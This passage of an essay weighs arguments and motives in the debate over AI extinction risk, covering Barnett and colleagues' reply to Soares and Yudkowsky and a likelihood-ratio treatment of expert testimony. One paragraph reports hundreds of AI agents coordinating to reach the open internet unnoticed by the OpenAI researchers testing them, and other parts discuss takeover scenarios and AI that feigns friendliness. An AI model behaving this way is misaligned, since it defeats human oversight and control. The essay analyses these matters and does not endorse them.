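The book compares training an AI with natural selection. It argues that nobody could have predicted from the pressure to survive and reproduce that humans would enjoy ice cream, and that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want either. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection could only change genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life. Training adjusts every connection in an AI's network directly, so it should give much more predictable results. They think training is better compared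 with a child's upbringing. For example, someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

They also reject the book's claim that developers will have only one try. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that a superintelligent machine that wanted to kill everyone would succeed, so its makers must get its goals right beforehand. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable. They give Microsoft as an example of something that would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They think developers will be able to find and correct problems along the way, as they have with each new version of ChatGPT.

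Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Soares and Yudkowsky's theory makes no predictions about current AI. If an AI behaves badly, Soares and Yudkowsky count this as a sign of alien goals, but if it behaves well, they say it was trained to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues say that by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

If a current AI would almost certainly act friendly whether or not its successors will be dangerous, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so friendly behaviour is very weak evidence either way. That makes the theory hard to test, but it could still be true. The complaint is therefore a better reason to distrust estimates above 90% than to feel sure that AI is safe. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, made the related point that some dangerous behaviour may appear only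 in AI capable enough to carry it out. One added that an AI with human desires might be dangerous too, since a superintelligent human would be.

Both sides can cite events since then. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that people rarely, if ever, catch AI plotting to kill everyone. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 revealed no such plot, but hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet without the knowledge of the OpenAI researchers running the test. OpenAI later discovered what had happened and published details, as developers who improve safety step by step are supposed to do, but it would have been more reassuring if they had noticed at the time.

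### Reasons to want the risk to be real

People can also have motives for believing that AI threatens humanity. A young programmer who feels his job is pointless may find purpose in helping to save the world. His friends may share this purpose, work for the same organisations and think less of people who dismiss the danger. He can hope for prestige as one of the few who foresaw the danger, and he may be paid to study it.

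A safety researcher also has a career to defend, because if she decided that the risk was negligible, she would have to conclude that she had spent that career on a problem that didn't exist. This would threaten her sense of meaning, just as accepting the risk threatens the moral standing of someone who builds AI. The safety researchers in Field's survey were by far the least likely to call the risks overstated. This could be because they were defending their careers, or because they had chosen those careers out of worry about the risks.

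Barnett and colleagues compare the methods of Soares and Yudkowsky to theology, because the book deals with beings that don't yet exist and ends in either salvation or doom. They object that nobody can test its claims, not just that it sounds religious or is wrong. The experiments on death and science found only weak evidence that threatened people turn to a substitute for religion, so they give little support to anyone who might go further and say that the idea of AI doom gives nonreligious people what religion gives believers.

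Group loyalty can make a belief look better supported than it is. If ten people adopt the estimate of a mentor they admire, a newcomer may think eleven experts reached the same view independently, when only the mentor worked it out. This can happen both among people who worry about AI and in a university department where everyone has picked up the idea that worrying is foolish.

Critics have also accused AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such talk increased investment, and think ChatGPT's success better explains the investment. They also note that industries usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did.

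### Arguments and testimony

We can't judge whether AI is dangerous from any of these motives. Even if Barnett and colleagues wrote their essay only because they couldn't bear to think of themselves as a danger to the world, it would still be true that training adjusts every connection in a network and that natural selection couldn't do this to a brain. Whether this difference makes AI's goals predictable is a question about networks, and anybody can examine it. Likewise, whether Yudkowsky enjoys being a prophet doesn't affect how hard it would be to switch off a superintelligent machine.

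Motives matter more when we have to take someone's word for something. Suppose an engineer with nothing at stake would call an AI system safe 90% of the time if it was safe and 30% if it was dangerous. Her reassurance has a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3, so it should move someone from even odds to 75% confidence that the system is safe. Another engineer, who owns shares in the company, would call the system safe 98% of the time if it was safe and 60% if it was dangerous. His reassurance has a ratio of only about 1.6, so it should move the same person from even odds to 62%.

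The shareholder's *warnings* deserve more weight than hers. She would call a dangerous system dangerous 70% of the time and a safe one dangerous 10% of the time, so her warning is 7 times as likely when the system is dangerous. His figures are 40% and 2%, a ratio of 20. This is why people pay attention when an employee of an AI company says that its work could kill everyone, particularly if he resigns over it. But the ratio would be lower if he stood to gain from the warning, for instance by winning the admiration of a group he wanted to join. The 1,100 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* also count for less than 1,100 independent warnings, because many of the signatories talk to one another and read the same things.

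Most real cases mix argument and testimony. A reader who can't follow the mathematics of training has to trust the person explaining it, and even one who can follow it may not know what the writer left out. A writer with a strong motive is more likely to omit inconvenient evidence, perhaps without noticing, so his silence about a problem is weak evidence that there isn't one. Mechanize sponsored Hanania's post about which experts to trust. Uuk, one of the philosophers who judged the sceptics' arguments, works for the Future of Life Institute, which proposed the six-month pause. It makes sense to look for the other side's best reply before relying on Hanania or Uuk, but who paid for the work matters much less to a reader who has checked its reasoning.
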